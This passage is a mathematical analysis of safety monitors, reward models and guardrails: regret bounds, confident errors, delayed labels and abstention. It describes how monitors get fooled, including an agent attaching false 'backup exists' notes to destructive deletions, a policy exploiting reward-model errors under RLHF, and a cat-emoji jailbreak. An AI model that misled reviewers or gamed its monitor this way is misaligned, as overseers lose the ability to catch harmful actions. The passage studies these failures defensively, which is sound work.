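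The errors their theorem describes are small, because the true value is close to the cutoff and the loss is the distance between them. The proof also assumes Gaussian noise rather than yes-or-no labels. But the example with migrations shows that a monitor can get stuck on a confident error in the same way.

Jiang and colleagues avoid random checks by adding an allowance for uncertainty to the estimate. Their learner flags x if

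$$\mu(x\cdot\hat\beta)+\rho\sqrt{x^\top A^{-1}x}>c,$$

where μ is the logistic function in the logistic case, $\hat\beta$ are the fitted weights, c is the cutoff, and A adds up $xx^\top$ over the labelled inputs. The square root is large for inputs unlike those that reviewers have labelled, so an unfamiliar action goes to review even if its estimated risk is low. The average loss falls to ε after on the order of 1/ε² rounds, up to logarithmic factors. The guarantee holds for any inputs, but the labels must follow a model in the class apart from noise.

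Some practical evidence counts against forced exploration. Jiang and colleagues report that Sculley found Helmbold and colleagues' method less effective than a simple greedy strategy for filtering spam. That result may not carry over to rare dangers, since spam is common and a danger that the monitor never flags produces no labels.

### Late labels

When labels arrive late, the monitor can repeat an error before anyone corrects it. Suppose many copies of the monitor run in parallel with the same weights, and the operator updates them together after every m judgments. If a new kind of danger appears m times before the next update, the copies may make m confident errors instead of one.

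When a fixed rule determines the labels, checking judgments in batches of m raises a Bayesian mixture's limit on confident errors by at most a factor of m. If a batch contains a confident error at level 0.01, the mixture gave that judgment's correct label a probability of at most 0.01. Its joint probability for all the batch's labels can't be higher, so the batch adds at least 4.6 nats to the total loss. If the total loss is at most 622 nats, at most 135 batches can contain a confident error, and each can contain at most m. With m = 100, the limit is 13,500 confident errors, or 300 for the class of a million rules.

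These limits soon become useless. A monitor that judges a million actions a month and updates once a day has an m of about 33,000. The limit for a million rules is then 100,000 confident errors a month, and the limit for the running example exceeds the number of judgments.

For learners other than the mixture, the standard method is to run several copies and let them take turns. Weinberger and Ordentlich introduced it for a fixed delay in *On delayed prediction of individual sequences* (2002). If each label arrives 99 rounds late, 100 copies can take turns, and each has its label before it predicts again. Joulani, György and Szepesvári (2013), in *Online Learning under Delayed Feedback*, extended the method to varying delays by starting a new copy whenever all existing ones are waiting. If a learner without delays has a regret of at most f(T), their expected regret is at most

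$$(G+1)\,f\!\left(\frac{T}{G+1}\right),$$

where G is the largest number of labels outstanding at any prediction (for random delays, its expected value). With 100 copies in the running example, this is 100 × 392 = 39,200 nats, which allows about 8,500 confident errors.

Weinberger and Ordentlich proved that this approach minimizes worst-case regret for a fixed delay, including under log loss, even though each copy learns from only 1 per cent of the labels. An adversary can present each new situation 100 times in a row, so the learner must judge all 100 cases before it can use the label from the first.

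Irregular delays weaken the regret guarantee more than their average length suggests, because labels pile up. Joulani and colleagues bound the expected peak number of outstanding labels when delays are independent and have the same distribution. For an average delay of 100 rounds over a million rounds, that bound is about 203, so the regret bound is multiplied by about 204.

The theorem of Joulani and colleagues requires f to be zero at zero, never decrease, and be concave, meaning that its growth never speeds up. Logarithmic and square-root bounds meet these conditions. The theorem also requires the delays to be independent of the predictions, which is harder to ensure. If reviewers start with the actions that look most dangerous, confident "safe" verdicts are checked last. If actions also arrive faster than reviewers can check them, those verdicts may never get a label, and the problem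 becomes apple tasting.

Delay increases regret much less when the data are random than when they are adversarial. Joulani and colleagues show that with random data, delay adds to the regret instead of multiplying it. *A Reduction from Delayed to Immediate Feedback for Online Convex Optimization* (2026) splits regret into a term without delay and a term for how much the predictions drift. A monitor whose predictions hardly change between updates therefore loses little from delay, but the first example of a new danger can change them abruptly.

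Some harm becomes apparent only years later. *Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays* (2016) reports that earlier work on unbounded delays needed strong assumptions or gave weak bounds. It proves convergence in the long run for randomly generated data, but convergence alone does not limit the number of errors in the first million rounds.

### When reviewers are consistently wrong

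A regret bound concerns the labels that reviewers give, which may differ from the truth. Random labeling errors largely cancel out, as the analysis of noisy labels showed, but errors that reviewers make every time do not.

Suppose an agent deletes 10,000 directories and attaches a note to each deletion saying that a backup exists. All the notes are false, but the reviewers trust them and label the deletions safe. The monitor is a mixture over a million rules, and one of them, "deletions are unsafe unless a note confirms a backup", correctly predicts every label in the million rounds.

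The monitor's total loss is then at most 13.8 nats. Each round where it gives the reviewer's label a probability below 0.99 adds more than 0.01 nats of loss, so there are at most 1,374 such rounds. The monitor therefore gives "unsafe" a probability of 0.01 or less for at least 8,626 of the deletions, even though each one destroys the only copy. It makes at most three confident errors when measured against the reviewers' labels.

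In this case, the regret bound guarantees that the monitor will be confidently wrong about actual safety. A monitor that recognised that the notes were false and gave "unsafe" a probability of 0.99 every time would incur a log loss of 46,000 nats on these deletions and violate the bound. Adding more reviewers would not help if they all trusted the notes.

Seeing the monitor's output can also mislead reviewers. In *Online guarantees and AI control*, Christiano distinguishes guarantees that treat the feedback as fixed from guarantees that allow it to depend on the system's output. Suppose reviewers see the monitor's probability and accept every verdict with a stated risk of 1 per cent or less. These verdicts are then all labelled "safe", so the record shows no unsafe cases that the monitor missed at that risk level. The regret bound still holds, but it compares the monitor with other models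 on labels that the monitor influenced. The operator can avoid this by hiding the probability until the reviewer has chosen a label.

False notes are harder to deal with. Christiano points out that a predictor trained on people's answers may learn to give their answer rather than the correct one. If people can't produce data that distinguish the two, they can't test which one it has learned. He adds that people can train for anything they can test, at least a little. Investigators of the deletions could look for the backups directly, though perhaps for only 1 per cent of all actions.

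What the monitor learns depends on how the operator uses these investigations. If the investigators' labels replace the reviewers' labels where available, about 100 of the 10,000 deletions become "unsafe" and 9,900 remain "safe". The best single probability of "unsafe" for such a deletion is then 0.01, so the monitor still learns to treat it as almost certainly safe. If the monitor instead learns only from a random 1 per cent of actions, each correctly labelled by investigators, the bound for random checks applies. When one of the million rules fits the investigators' labels, the expected number of confident errors about actual safety is at most 300.

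An operator makes a similar mistake by recording every unreviewed action as safe. *Fraud Detection via Bayesian Positive-Unlabeled Learning with Gaussian Processes and Multilayer Networks* (2026) describes this problem for audits, where fraud may go unrecorded because nobody audited the case or because the audit missed it. If a case is fraudulent with probability p and a share η of fraud goes unrecorded, the probability of a recorded fraud is (1 − η)p. If the operator checks 1 per cent of actions, η is 0.99, so an action that is certain to be unsafe has only a 1 per cent chance of being recorded as unsafe. The paper's model estimates η from the data but assumes it is the same for every case. False notes violate that assumption because they hide one kind of danger much more often than others.

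## How far are real streams of inputs from the worst case?

Regret bounds hold even when an attacker chooses every input after studying the monitor's weights. Most inputs do not come from such an attacker. An agent's routine file reads, for example, do not depend on what the monitor has learned. When inputs are at least partly random, a regret bound implies more, and some model classes that no learner can handle in the worst case become learnable. A language model in training is more like such an attacker, because training pushes it towards responses that the reward model scores too high.

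### Independent draws from one distribution

Suppose every action and its label come independently from one fixed distribution. A developer trains the monitor online for T rounds, saves a copy before each round, and at the end picks one of the T copies at random and freezes it. Each copy made its online prediction on a case it had never seen, from the same distribution as all future cases. The frozen copy's expected loss on a new case is therefore the online learner's expected average loss, so

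$$\mathbb E[\text{loss on a new case}]\;\le\;\min_w \mathbb E\big[\ell(p_w(x),y)\big]+\frac{R_T}{T}.$$

Learning theorists call this step online-to-batch conversion. The developer can also average the probabilities of all T copies, which does at least as well because log loss is convex.

A confident error at level 0.01 adds at least 4.6 nats, so dividing the right-hand side by 4.6 bounds the probability of such an error on the next case. In the running example, with fixed-rule labels and the comparator loss left out, that probability is at most 0.000622/4.6, or about one in 7,400. After only 10,000 labels, the bound is one in 117. For a class of a million rules, the bound is three in a million after a million labels. If the labels are noisy but well-specified, the frozen monitor has at most a one in 2,600 chance of assigning a probability of 1 per cent when the true probability is at least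 50 per cent.

An error rate of one in 7,400 still allows the frozen monitor to miss every unsafe action if only one action in 10,000 is unsafe. If the operator wants it to miss at most a tenth of them at level 0.01, the limit must fall to one confident error in 100,000 actions. Under the 529-nat bound for labels with a margin of 0.01, the developer needs about 11.5 million labelled actions to reach that limit.

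### Classes that random inputs make learnable

Suppose a monitor judges deletions only by the size of the directory, and every deletion above some unknown cutoff is unsafe. In each round, an adversary can submit a directory whose size is halfway between the largest known safe size and the smallest known unsafe one, then choose the label to which the monitor gave the lower probability. Some cutoff still fits all the labels, so the best rule has zero loss, while the monitor's loss is at least 0.69 nats per round.

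When sizes are random and independent, the monitor can soon classify almost every new one with certainty. The size in round t is uncertain only if it falls in the gap between the known safe and known unsafe sizes, which means it is closer to the cutoff than every earlier size on its side. At most two of the first t sizes are the closest on their side, and each of the t is equally likely to be the newest, so the chance of an uncertain case in round t is at most 2/t. Over a million rounds, this adds up to at most about 28 uncertain cases on average.

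Bhatt, Haghtalab and Shetty (2023), in *Smoothed Analysis of Sequential Probability Assignment*, describe the same contrast for models that assign one probability to inputs below a cutoff and another to inputs above it. The log-loss regret for these models is of order ln T when the inputs are independent and of order T when an adversary chooses them.

*Expected Worst Case Regret via Stochastic Sequential Covering* (Wu, Heidari and colleagues, 2023) extends the argument to other classes. The inputs are independent draws from an unknown distribution, but an adversary may still choose the labels. Past inputs certify a new one if all rules that agree on the past inputs also agree on the new one. For classes with a finite "star number" s, the chance that the input in round t is not certified is at most s/t, so the log-loss regret is of order s ln T. A single cutoff has s = 2, which gives the 2/t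 above.

Linear on/off rules with many features need a different measure, the VC dimension, which is the largest number of inputs that the rules in a class can label in every possible way. It equals 100 for linear rules on 100 features. Wu, Heidari and colleagues give a regret bound of order VC × ln² T for such classes. An earlier bound was of order √(VC × T). For a million rounds and 100 features, the new expression is about 19,100 and the old one is 10,000. Ignoring constants, the new bound becomes smaller only after about six million rounds. Whether ln T is achievable for linear rules with two or more features is an open problem.

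For some classes of rules, regret is as large on random inputs as in the worst case. Suppose inputs are random real numbers and a rule can list up to a million specific numbers as unsafe. A rule written before the inputs are drawn will almost surely list none of them. But a rule chosen in hindsight can match any labels over the first million rounds, even coin tosses, on which the learner must lose an average of at least 0.69 nats a round. The VC dimension, which is a million here, correctly indicates this large regret.

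#### Between random and adversarial

Smoothed analysis covers the cases between these extremes. In each round, the adversary chooses a distribution based on the past, and the input is drawn from it. This distribution cannot give any set of inputs more than 1/σ times its probability under some base distribution. With σ = 1, the inputs are independent draws from the base distribution, and as σ approaches 0, the adversary becomes unrestricted. If the base distribution is ordinary traffic and σ = 0.01, an attacker can raise a kind of action from 0.1 per cent of traffic to at most 10 per cent of the stream.

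Bhatt and colleagues prove a regret bound of order d ln(T/σ) for classes of VC dimension d, even with worst-case labels. Their proof draws k inputs from the base distribution in each round. The adversary's input can be made to match one of them except with probability $(1-\sigma)^k$, so the adversary is in effect choosing from a pool of kT inputs. This replacement adds at most $T^2(1-\sigma)^k$ to the regret bound.

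For the deletion cutoff with σ = 0.01 and a million rounds, setting k = 2,750 reduces that extra regret to about 1 nat. The pool then contains 2.75 billion sizes, which a cutoff can divide in 2.75 billion ways. A mixture over those divisions has a regret of at most ln(2.75 billion), or 21.7 nats, so the total is at most about 22.7 nats. If some cutoff is always right, this allows about five confident errors at level 0.01 in expectation.

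This requires the learner to know the base distribution. *Sequential Probability Assignment against Smoothed Adversaries with Unknown Base Measure* removes that requirement for well-specified labels, but its regret bound is of order √(dT/σ), up to logarithmic factors. For one cutoff and σ = 0.01, that is about 10,000. The paper also proves a lower bound showing that the extra regret is unavoidable for some natural classes.

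Practical algorithms have much higher regret than the mixture. Bhatt and colleagues give a method that needs only repeated maximum-likelihood fits, with regret of order $T^{4/5}\sqrt{d/\sigma}$. For a million rounds with d = 100 and σ = 0.01, this expression equals 6.3 million nats, while always answering 0.5 has a regret of at most about 693,000 nats.

Smoothness is a plausible assumption when attackers recombine ordinary actions. It fails for an attack that never occurs in ordinary traffic, because the attack's base probability is zero and no finite multiple of zero is positive. Logistic models with bounded weights do not need the assumption, because their 622-nat bound holds for every sequence of inputs.

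### A criterion that changes

So far, the same rule has determined every label. But a company may revise its safety policy, so that an action that was safe in March is unsafe in April. An ordinary mixture over on/off rules cannot recover from such a change, because the old labels have reduced the new rule's probability to zero and no later label can raise it.

A method called fixed share prevents this. After each update, the learner takes a small fraction α of every rule's credence and redistributes it equally among all N rules, so no rule's credence falls below α/N. This is equivalent to a Bayesian mixture over sequences of rules in which the correct rule changes with probability α after each round.

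The regret bound follows from the prior probability of the correct sequence. For k changes, it is

$$(k+1)\ln N+k\ln\frac1\alpha+(T-1-k)\ln\frac{1}{1-\alpha}.$$

The best choice of α is about k/T. With a million rules, a million rounds and ten changes, the bound is 277 nats, compared with 13.8 if the rule never changes. The limit on confident errors at level 0.01 rises from three to 60. Each change adds about 25 nats, enough for five confident errors, because the new rule may start with a credence of only one in 100 billion. The original 13.8 nats still apply, and the remaining 10 come from allowing for a change in every round, including those without one.

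The running example's logistic model must learn 100 new weights after each change. With ten changes at equal intervals, the bound is about 5,650 nats, which allows more than 1,200 confident errors. Much of this regret is avoidable if revisions are small and the operator knows which part of the policy changed. Announcing each revision to the monitor also removes the regret from having to detect revisions, but that is only about 125 of the 5,650 nats.

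### A policy trained against the reward model

In RLHF, the language model being trained, called the policy, learns to write responses that the reward model scores highly. When the reward model underestimates a response's danger, the policy writes that response more often. Overestimates make a response less frequent, so the errors that accumulate are mostly unsafe responses rated as safe.

Delivering the highest-scoring of several responses is a simple form of optimization that undermines the guarantee for independent draws. Suppose a frozen reward model is confidently wrong about one response in 7,400 and scores those responses above all others. If the system generates N responses independently and delivers the one with the highest score, it delivers a misjudged response 13 per cent of the time with N = 1,000 and 74 per cent of the time with N = 10,000, although the reward model's error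 rate on the original distribution remains one in 7,400.

The bounds still hold when inputs are chosen adaptively, because their proofs don't use the distribution of the inputs. In the running example, if people label every response by a fixed rule and the reward model updates after each label, the policy's responses can cause at most 135 confident errors at level 0.01.

As with late labels, this protection depends on frequent updates. If developers update the reward model only after every 100,000 responses, the limit of 135 applies to the number of batches that contain a confident error. A million responses make only ten batches, so any number of confident errors would stay within the limit.

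#### How far the policy can move

Developers usually penalize the policy for departing from a reference policy, typically the language model before RLHF. The penalty is the KL divergence between the two, divided by a number η, so a larger η allows more optimization. Wu and colleagues, in their work on greedy sampling for RLHF, point out that this penalty limits how far the optimal policy can move from the reference policy. If all rewards lie between 0 and 1, the optimal policy gives every response between $e^{-\eta}$ and $e^{\eta}$ times its probability under the reference policy.

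A guarantee for independent draws from the reference policy therefore weakens by a factor of at most $e^\eta$ when the scores have a range of 1. At η = 5, the factor is 148, and an error rate of one in 7,400 can rise to 2 per cent. At η = 9, the factor is 8,100, which pushes the bound above 100 per cent, so it no longer guarantees anything. For other ranges, the exponent is η multiplied by the range. Scores in the running example run from −10 to 10, so the guarantee disappears at an η of about 0.45.

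The same limit makes the policy's output a smoothed stream with σ = $e^{-\eta}$, provided that the prompts come from a fixed distribution. The base distribution is the reference policy, which developers can sample from freely. In the bound of order d ln(T/σ), ln(1/σ) equals η, so even η = 9 increases the expression for a million rounds by only about 65 per cent. An online learner therefore loses far less from optimization than a frozen one. But users who choose prompts to mislead the system break the assumption about prompts, because the KL penalty restricts only the responses.

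### Low training error and a bad policy

*The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang and colleagues, 2025) covers the frozen case in general. A data distribution counts as safe in the paper if every reward model with an average error below ε on it leads to a policy with regret below L. Regret is the true reward that the policy gives up relative to the best policy, as a share of the difference in true reward between the best and worst policies. Error is measured as a share of the range of the true reward.

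If the training data include every possible case with positive probability, some small enough ε makes the distribution safe. The required ε can be tiny. Lukas Fluri's summary of the paper gives a sufficient condition,

$$\varepsilon<\frac{1-\gamma}{\sqrt2}\cdot\frac{\operatorname{range}J}{\operatorname{range}R}\cdot D_{\min}\cdot L,$$

where γ discounts later rewards, range R is the spread of the reward for single actions, range J is the spread of total reward across policies, and $D_{\min}$ is the probability of the rarest case in the training data. The condition is tight up to a factor of √2. The total discounted reward cannot vary by more than range R/(1−γ), so the right-hand side is at most 0.71 × $D_{\min}$ × L. If the rarest case has a probability of one in a million and the developer accepts a regret of 10 per cent, the average error must be below 0.00000007.

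For a fixed ε, the paper proves that a distribution is unsafe whenever some bad policy acts only in cases whose total probability in the data is below ε. A reward model can then be almost perfect elsewhere and give those cases a very high reward. The summary's example is a chatbot that refuses a dangerous request in normal text but answers it when a cat emoji replaces every space. Such text is so rare in the training data that an error on it hardly affects the average.

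Rare, confident errors also have little effect on average log loss. Suppose one training case in a million is a dangerous answer in the emoji style, and the reward model gives it a 0.01 probability of being unsafe. This adds 0.0000046 nats to the average loss, less than a hundredth of the average regret that the running example's bound permits.

Better data collection doesn't always help. If at least 1/ε bad policies use entirely different responses, every data distribution is unsafe, because the responses of at least one of those policies must make up a fraction ε or less of the data. For an ε of 0.001, a thousand distinct styles of harmful answer are enough. An online learner would be trained on the styles that the policy adopts, but if the styles share no features, it may still make a separate confident error on each one.

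Fluri and colleagues prove similar results for training with a penalty such as KL divergence, although the harmful responses then have to be rarer in the data. Their results are consistent with the factor of $e^\eta$, which assumes rewards between 0 and 1, because their construction lets the reward model assign arbitrarily large rewards to rare responses, and a large enough reward outweighs any fixed penalty. If developers cap rewards at 1 and use η = 5, a harmful style with a reference probability of one in a million can make up at most about one response in 6,700.

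Fluri's summary stresses that the results are worst-case. They show that a bad reward model with low error exists, but not that training would find it, and deep learning often does better than the worst case. The summary calls them only weak evidence that current methods are unready for high-stakes use.

### Greedy alignment with bounded regret

*Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (Kang, 2026) reaches a much more optimistic conclusion about online training. In each round, the system draws responses from its current policy and a person picks the best one. The system then refits a Bradley-Terry reward model, or its extension to more than two responses, to all choices so far and computes a new policy with a KL penalty. The method is greedy because it optimizes the current reward estimate without a bonus for exploring uncertain responses.

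Wu and colleagues had shown that the regret of such a method, measured for the whole randomized policy, grows only logarithmically with T. Kang uses an easier measure, which the paper calls temperature-zero regret. This is the true reward lost by delivering the response that the learned reward model ranks first. Its expected total stays below a constant no matter how many rounds there are.

The theorem needs several conditions:

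- The true reward belongs to the class that the system fits, and that class is compact, which rules out unlimited scores.
- For every reward function in the class, the best response to practically every prompt beats all others by at least some fixed margin.
- The system finds the exact best fit in every round.
- Prompts come independently from one distribution, and neither the reference policy nor η ever changes.

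Under the first two conditions, a fitted reward either picks the best response for practically every prompt or loses at least a fixed amount on average. A reward that loses this amount also has a higher log loss on comparisons from the reference policy, by at least some gap. The KL penalty keeps every response's probability within a constant factor of its reference value, so the log loss is also higher on comparisons from the current policy. The chance that the system still fits a wrong reward therefore falls exponentially with the number of comparisons, and the expected losses have a finite sum.

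That sum can be enormous. Kang's explicit bound is

$$\Delta_{\max}\left(1+\left\lceil\frac{\ln(2N)}{c}\right\rceil+\frac{1}{e^{c}-1}\right),\qquad c=\frac{g^2}{128\,(\ln K+2B)^2},$$

where $\Delta_{\max}$ is the largest possible loss in a round, N measures the size of the class, K is the number of responses per comparison, B is the largest absolute score, and g is the log-loss gap under the reference policy divided by $e^{2\eta BK}$. Take K = 2, B = 1, η = 1 and a gap of 0.1 nats. Then c is about 0.0000000036, and the bound exceeds the harm from 460 million of the worst possible rounds. The theorem says nothing useful about the first million.

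The rare harmful style explains why Kang's result is compatible with that of Fluri and colleagues. If two reward functions differ only on a style that the reference policy uses once in a million responses, comparisons hardly distinguish them, and the gap is roughly one in a million. The bound grows with the inverse square of the gap, so it is roughly a trillion times larger than it would be for a gap of about 1.

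The usual linear classes also fail the margin condition, because a class with all weight vectors of length up to B contains the zero vector, which gives every response the same score. Even when the right response is ranked first, the ranking only compares it with the other responses and doesn't determine whether it is safe.

Kang illustrates the theorem with a simulation with six possible responses and prompts described by five numbers. The code generated random problems until it found one, the 47th, in which the best response led by at least 0.2 for each of 20,000 prompts. The smallest lead was 0.27. The simulation ran 50 times for each of three values of η, with 200 rounds per run. The regret per round fell to nearly zero well before round 100.

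The paper acknowledges that the fitted class in the simulation violates the margin condition and that the numerical fit is not exact. The reference policy chose each of the six responses equally often, so the simulation does not test rare cases such as a harmful style that appears once in a million responses. The simulation shows that the method can learn much faster than the bound guarantees when all responses are common.

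### What experiments have measured

Developers were updating reward models during training well before these theorems. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Bai and colleagues at Anthropic regularly updated their preference models with new human comparisons. Li and colleagues cite that project and Llama 2 as practical evidence that repeated rounds of data collection can significantly improve a model.

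Li and colleagues also tested their one-pass algorithm on features from Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The comparisons came from UltraFeedback, a dataset with about 64,000 prompts for tasks such as question answering and summarization. In the first test, the reward model learned from 30,000 randomly chosen comparisons. Its loss fell faster than with a conventional maximum-likelihood fit, and its test accuracy was higher, especially during the first 10,000 comparisons.

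In the second test, each method could choose 6,400 comparisons to learn from. The following table gives the averages over five runs.

| How the method chose comparisons | How it updated | Test accuracy | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | Maximum likelihood | 69.5% | 4,876 s |
| By uncertainty | Maximum likelihood | 69.8% | 4,982 s |
| At random | One pass | 69.0% | 1,456 s |
| By uncertainty | One pass | 70.4% | 1,489 s |

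The one-pass method was more than three times as fast, and the accuracies differed by only about 1.5 percentage points. The implementation approximates the matrix in the theoretical update because storing the exact matrix for 4,096 features takes a lot of memory, so the experiment doesn't test the theorem's exact algorithm.

A third test simulated deployment by splitting the dataset into 20 chunks and processing them in order. The method of Li and colleagues earned more cumulative reward and won more comparisons than three alternatives: picking responses at random, picking the two best, and pairing the best with the worst. These alternatives differ in how they select responses, so the test doesn't measure how much worse a frozen reward model would have done on the same stream.

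Accuracy is a poor guide to how often a reward model is confidently wrong. A model that predicts 70.4 per cent of comparisons correctly could be confidently wrong on none of them or on nearly 30 per cent. Li and colleagues plot the average loss but do not report the cumulative log loss for the deployment test, and neither they nor Kang count confident errors.

Field data have a similar gap. The Sangfor guardrail needed 16 to 24 hours to adapt to a new threat. A monitor that judges a million actions a month would make 22,000 to 33,000 judgments in that time, but we can't tell from the adaptation time alone how many of them would be confidently wrong.

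#### How to count confident errors on a live stream

To make the measurement, the operator stores the monitor's probability for each action before anyone labels it, and sends a random sample of actions to reviewers who can't see that probability. The loss on each label is minus the logarithm of the probability the monitor gave that label, and the cumulative log loss is the sum of these losses. If the sampling rate differs between kinds of action, the operator divides each loss and each error by the rate for that kind. To find the regret on the sample, the operator afterwards fits the best fixed model to all the labels and subtracts its loss from the monitor's.

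The operator should count confident errors separately, split them into missed unsafe cases and false alarms, and compare the count with the number expected from the monitor's own probabilities. If the monitor gives each of 10,000 reviewed actions a 0.005 probability of being unsafe, a perfectly calibrated monitor would make about 50 confident errors, and 500 would be alarming.

A frozen copy of the monitor can judge the same actions without being able to block them. The difference between the two monitors' cumulative losses then measures the benefit of continued learning on that stream. But if the live monitor's verdicts change what the agent does next, the stream differs from the one the frozen copy's verdicts would have produced.

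The cumulative loss also shows when traffic has changed. Suppose a monitor always gives its verdict a probability of 0.95. At 95 per cent accuracy it loses 0.20 nats per label on average, and at 80 per cent it loses 0.64. Labels for a hundred randomly chosen inputs would usually be enough to notice the difference.

Bounding the rate of rare errors takes far more labels. If reviewers check 10,000 random actions and find no confident error, the operator can be 95 per cent sure only that the rate is below about 3 in 10,000, or 300 in a million. To confirm with the same confidence that the rate is below the running example's 135 in a million, reviewers would have to check about 22,200 actions without finding a confident error.

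## Can confident errors be avoided by asking a human?

Asking a human about low-confidence cases does not prevent confident errors, because the monitor never asks about cases where its confidence is high. Suppose the monitor in the running example asks whenever it gives both labels a probability below 0.99. If the labels follow a fixed rule, each case it asks about adds at least 0.01 nats to its loss, so the 622-nat bound allows at most about 61,900 questions. The same bound still allows up to 135 confident errors. To prevent them, the monitor needs another sign that it may be wrong, such as disagreement among the models that still fit the labels.

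### Asking whenever the surviving rules disagree

A monitor can avoid all errors if it has a class of a million rules, one of which predicts every label correctly. It judges an action only if all the rules that fit the past labels agree on it, and otherwise asks a reviewer. The correct rule always fits the past labels, so any unanimous judgment is correct. Each answer eliminates at least one rule, as each false alarm does in apple tasting, so the monitor asks at most 999,999 questions.

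If every action is in fact safe and each wrong rule singles out one action as unsafe, as in the example of the consistent predictor, the monitor has to ask about all 999,999 actions.

Learning theorists call this "knows what it knows" learning. Li, Littman and Walsh introduced it, and Sayedi, Zadimoghaddam and Blum relaxed it to allow some mistakes, according to *Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention* (Goel, Hanneke and colleagues, 2023).

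Allowing the monitor one mistake avoids most of the questions. It asks only when the smaller side of a disagreement has more than 1,000 surviving rules, and otherwise goes with the majority. Each question eliminates more than 1,000 rules, so the monitor asks fewer than 1,000 questions this way. If the majority is wrong, at most 1,000 rules survive. The monitor then asks about every disagreement, which takes at most 999 more questions. With k mistakes allowed and N rules, the same method needs at most about $(k+1)N^{1/(k+1)}$ questions.

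| Mistakes allowed | Most questions needed with a million rules |
|---|---|
| 0 | 999,999 |
| 1 | about 2,000 |
| 2 | about 300 |
| 5 | about 60 |
| 19 | 0 |

The last row is the halving predictor, which never asks a human. An operator could allow two mistakes on server restarts and none on deletions. The predictor would then need many questions only for deletions, where an error is irreversible.

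### When an attacker can provoke questions

For infinite classes, there may be no limit to how many questions the monitor asks. Suppose, for example, that deletions are unsafe above an unknown directory size. An attacker can keep submitting sizes on which the cutoffs that fit the answers so far disagree, so the monitor asks in every round.

Goel and colleagues study a stream of independent draws from one distribution, into which an attacker may insert any number of other inputs. All labels are correct. The learner may abstain on any input. Wrong answers always count as errors, but abstentions count only on inputs the attacker did not insert. The learner is not told which inputs were inserted.

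If the learner knows the distribution of ordinary inputs, their method makes on the order of d² ln T mistakes for a class of VC dimension d. *Adversarial Resilience against Clean-Label Attacks in Realizable and Noisy Settings* (2025) gives the accompanying limit on needless abstentions as 6d in expectation. Blanchard, Edelman and colleagues (2026), in *Tight Mistake—Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections*, reduce the mistakes to at most

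$$\frac{d\,\ln(1+\beta)}{\ln(4/3)},$$

with at most 2T/β needless abstentions in expectation. The operator chooses β. With β = T = 1,000,000, the limits for the directory-size cutoff are 48 mistakes and two needless questions. For linear rules with 100 features, they are about 4,800 and two.

In the cutoff example, let p be the probability that an ordinary deletion falls in the gap between the known safe and known unsafe sizes. The learner tracks 1 + βp. When a size in the gap arrives, the learner asks a human if this number would stay above three quarters of its current value after either label. Otherwise it predicts the label that would leave the number larger, so a mistake reduces the number by at least a quarter. The number starts at no more than 1,000,001 and never falls below 1, so the learner can make at most 48 mistakes.

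Each label would leave one part of the gap, and the two parts add up to p. Both can therefore exceed three quarters only when βp is below 1, so the learner starts asking only once an ordinary deletion has less than a one in a million chance of landing in the gap. Until then it guesses, and it may guess wrong.

An operator rarely knows the exact distribution of ordinary traffic. Blanchard and colleagues prove that the best guarantee without that knowledge is on the order of $T^{\alpha}$ mistakes and $dT^{1-\alpha}$ needless abstentions, for any α from 0 up to 1. With 100 features and a million rounds, choosing α to make the two equal gives about 10,000 of each, ignoring constants. This assumes that the attacker fixed the inserted inputs in advance. For attackers who react to the learner, the bound for linear rules contains the fifth power of the number of features, so it is useless at 100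 features.

None of these results limits how many questions reviewers get about inserted inputs. An attacker who can't cause many errors can still flood the reviewers with questions, leaving them less time for everything else.

### Keeping every plausible hypothesis

When labels are noisy, no single label can rule out a hypothesis with certainty. The monitor can instead approve an action only if every hypothesis with posterior credence above a threshold assigns it a low risk. The threshold must be low enough that the true hypothesis stays above it, even after a run of misleading labels.

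Let $c_t$ be the credence of the true hypothesis after round t, and let $W_t = 1/c_t$. When a label y arrives, the update multiplies W by $q(y)/q^*(y)$, where q(y) is the mixture's probability for that label and q*(y) is the true one. The expected factor is

$$\mathbb E_{t-1}\Big[\frac{W_t}{W_{t-1}}\Big]=\sum_{y:\,q^*(y)>0} q^*(y)\,\frac{q(y)}{q^*(y)}\;\le\;1 .$$

W is therefore a supermartingale, and by Ville's inequality the chance that it ever reaches 1/δ times its starting value is at most δ. So with probability at least 1 − δ, the credence of the true hypothesis never falls below δ times its prior. For example, if there are a million hypotheses with equal priors and δ = 0.001, a monitor that considers every hypothesis with a credence of at least one in a billion will always consider the true one, with probability at least 99.9 per cent.

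*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) uses this fact to build a guardrail. The guardrail keeps a hypothesis if its credence is at least α times the total credence of all hypotheses ranked at or above it. It blocks an action if the highest risk that any kept hypothesis assigns to the action exceeds a limit C. If α is below δ times the true hypothesis's prior, then with probability at least 1 − δ, the true risk of every action in every round is no greater than this highest risk.

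The guardrail and an ordinary mixture treat the deletion of the backup differently. Suppose hypotheses with a total credence of 0.4 per cent imply that the directory holds the only copy, and all the others imply that the deletion is harmless. The mixture then assigns "unsafe" a probability of 0.4 per cent, and an operator who approves anything below 1 per cent approves the deletion. The guardrail stops the deletion, and a human can look for another copy.

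Being this cautious requires many questions. In the class where each rule marks one action as unsafe, suppose reviewers give the wrong label one time in ten. Each "safe" label on an action divides the monitor's credence in the rule that marks it unsafe by about nine, and each "unsafe" label multiplies that credence by about nine. To lower it from one in a million to below one in a billion, the monitor needs four more "safe" labels than "unsafe" ones, which takes five labels on average. These errors raise the worst case from about one million questions to about five million.

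The guarantee also limits the risk of each action, not the total number of harmful actions. With C = 1 per cent, a million approved actions could include 10,000 unsafe ones. Bengio and colleagues observed this problem in a simulation where an agent chooses one of ten options in each of up to 25 rounds, and an unusually high reward sets off an explosion that ends the run. Even a guardrail that used the true risks allowed many explosions at a limit of 10 per cent, because 25 actions at that risk have a 93 per cent chance of causing at least one.

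In the same simulation, the results depended heavily on α. The guardrail rejected almost every action when α was near 0, so the agent was safe but earned little. When α was near 1, the guardrail rarely intervened, explosions were frequent, and it usually underestimated the risk of actions whose true risk was 50 per cent. Intermediate values did about as well as using the mixture's probability.

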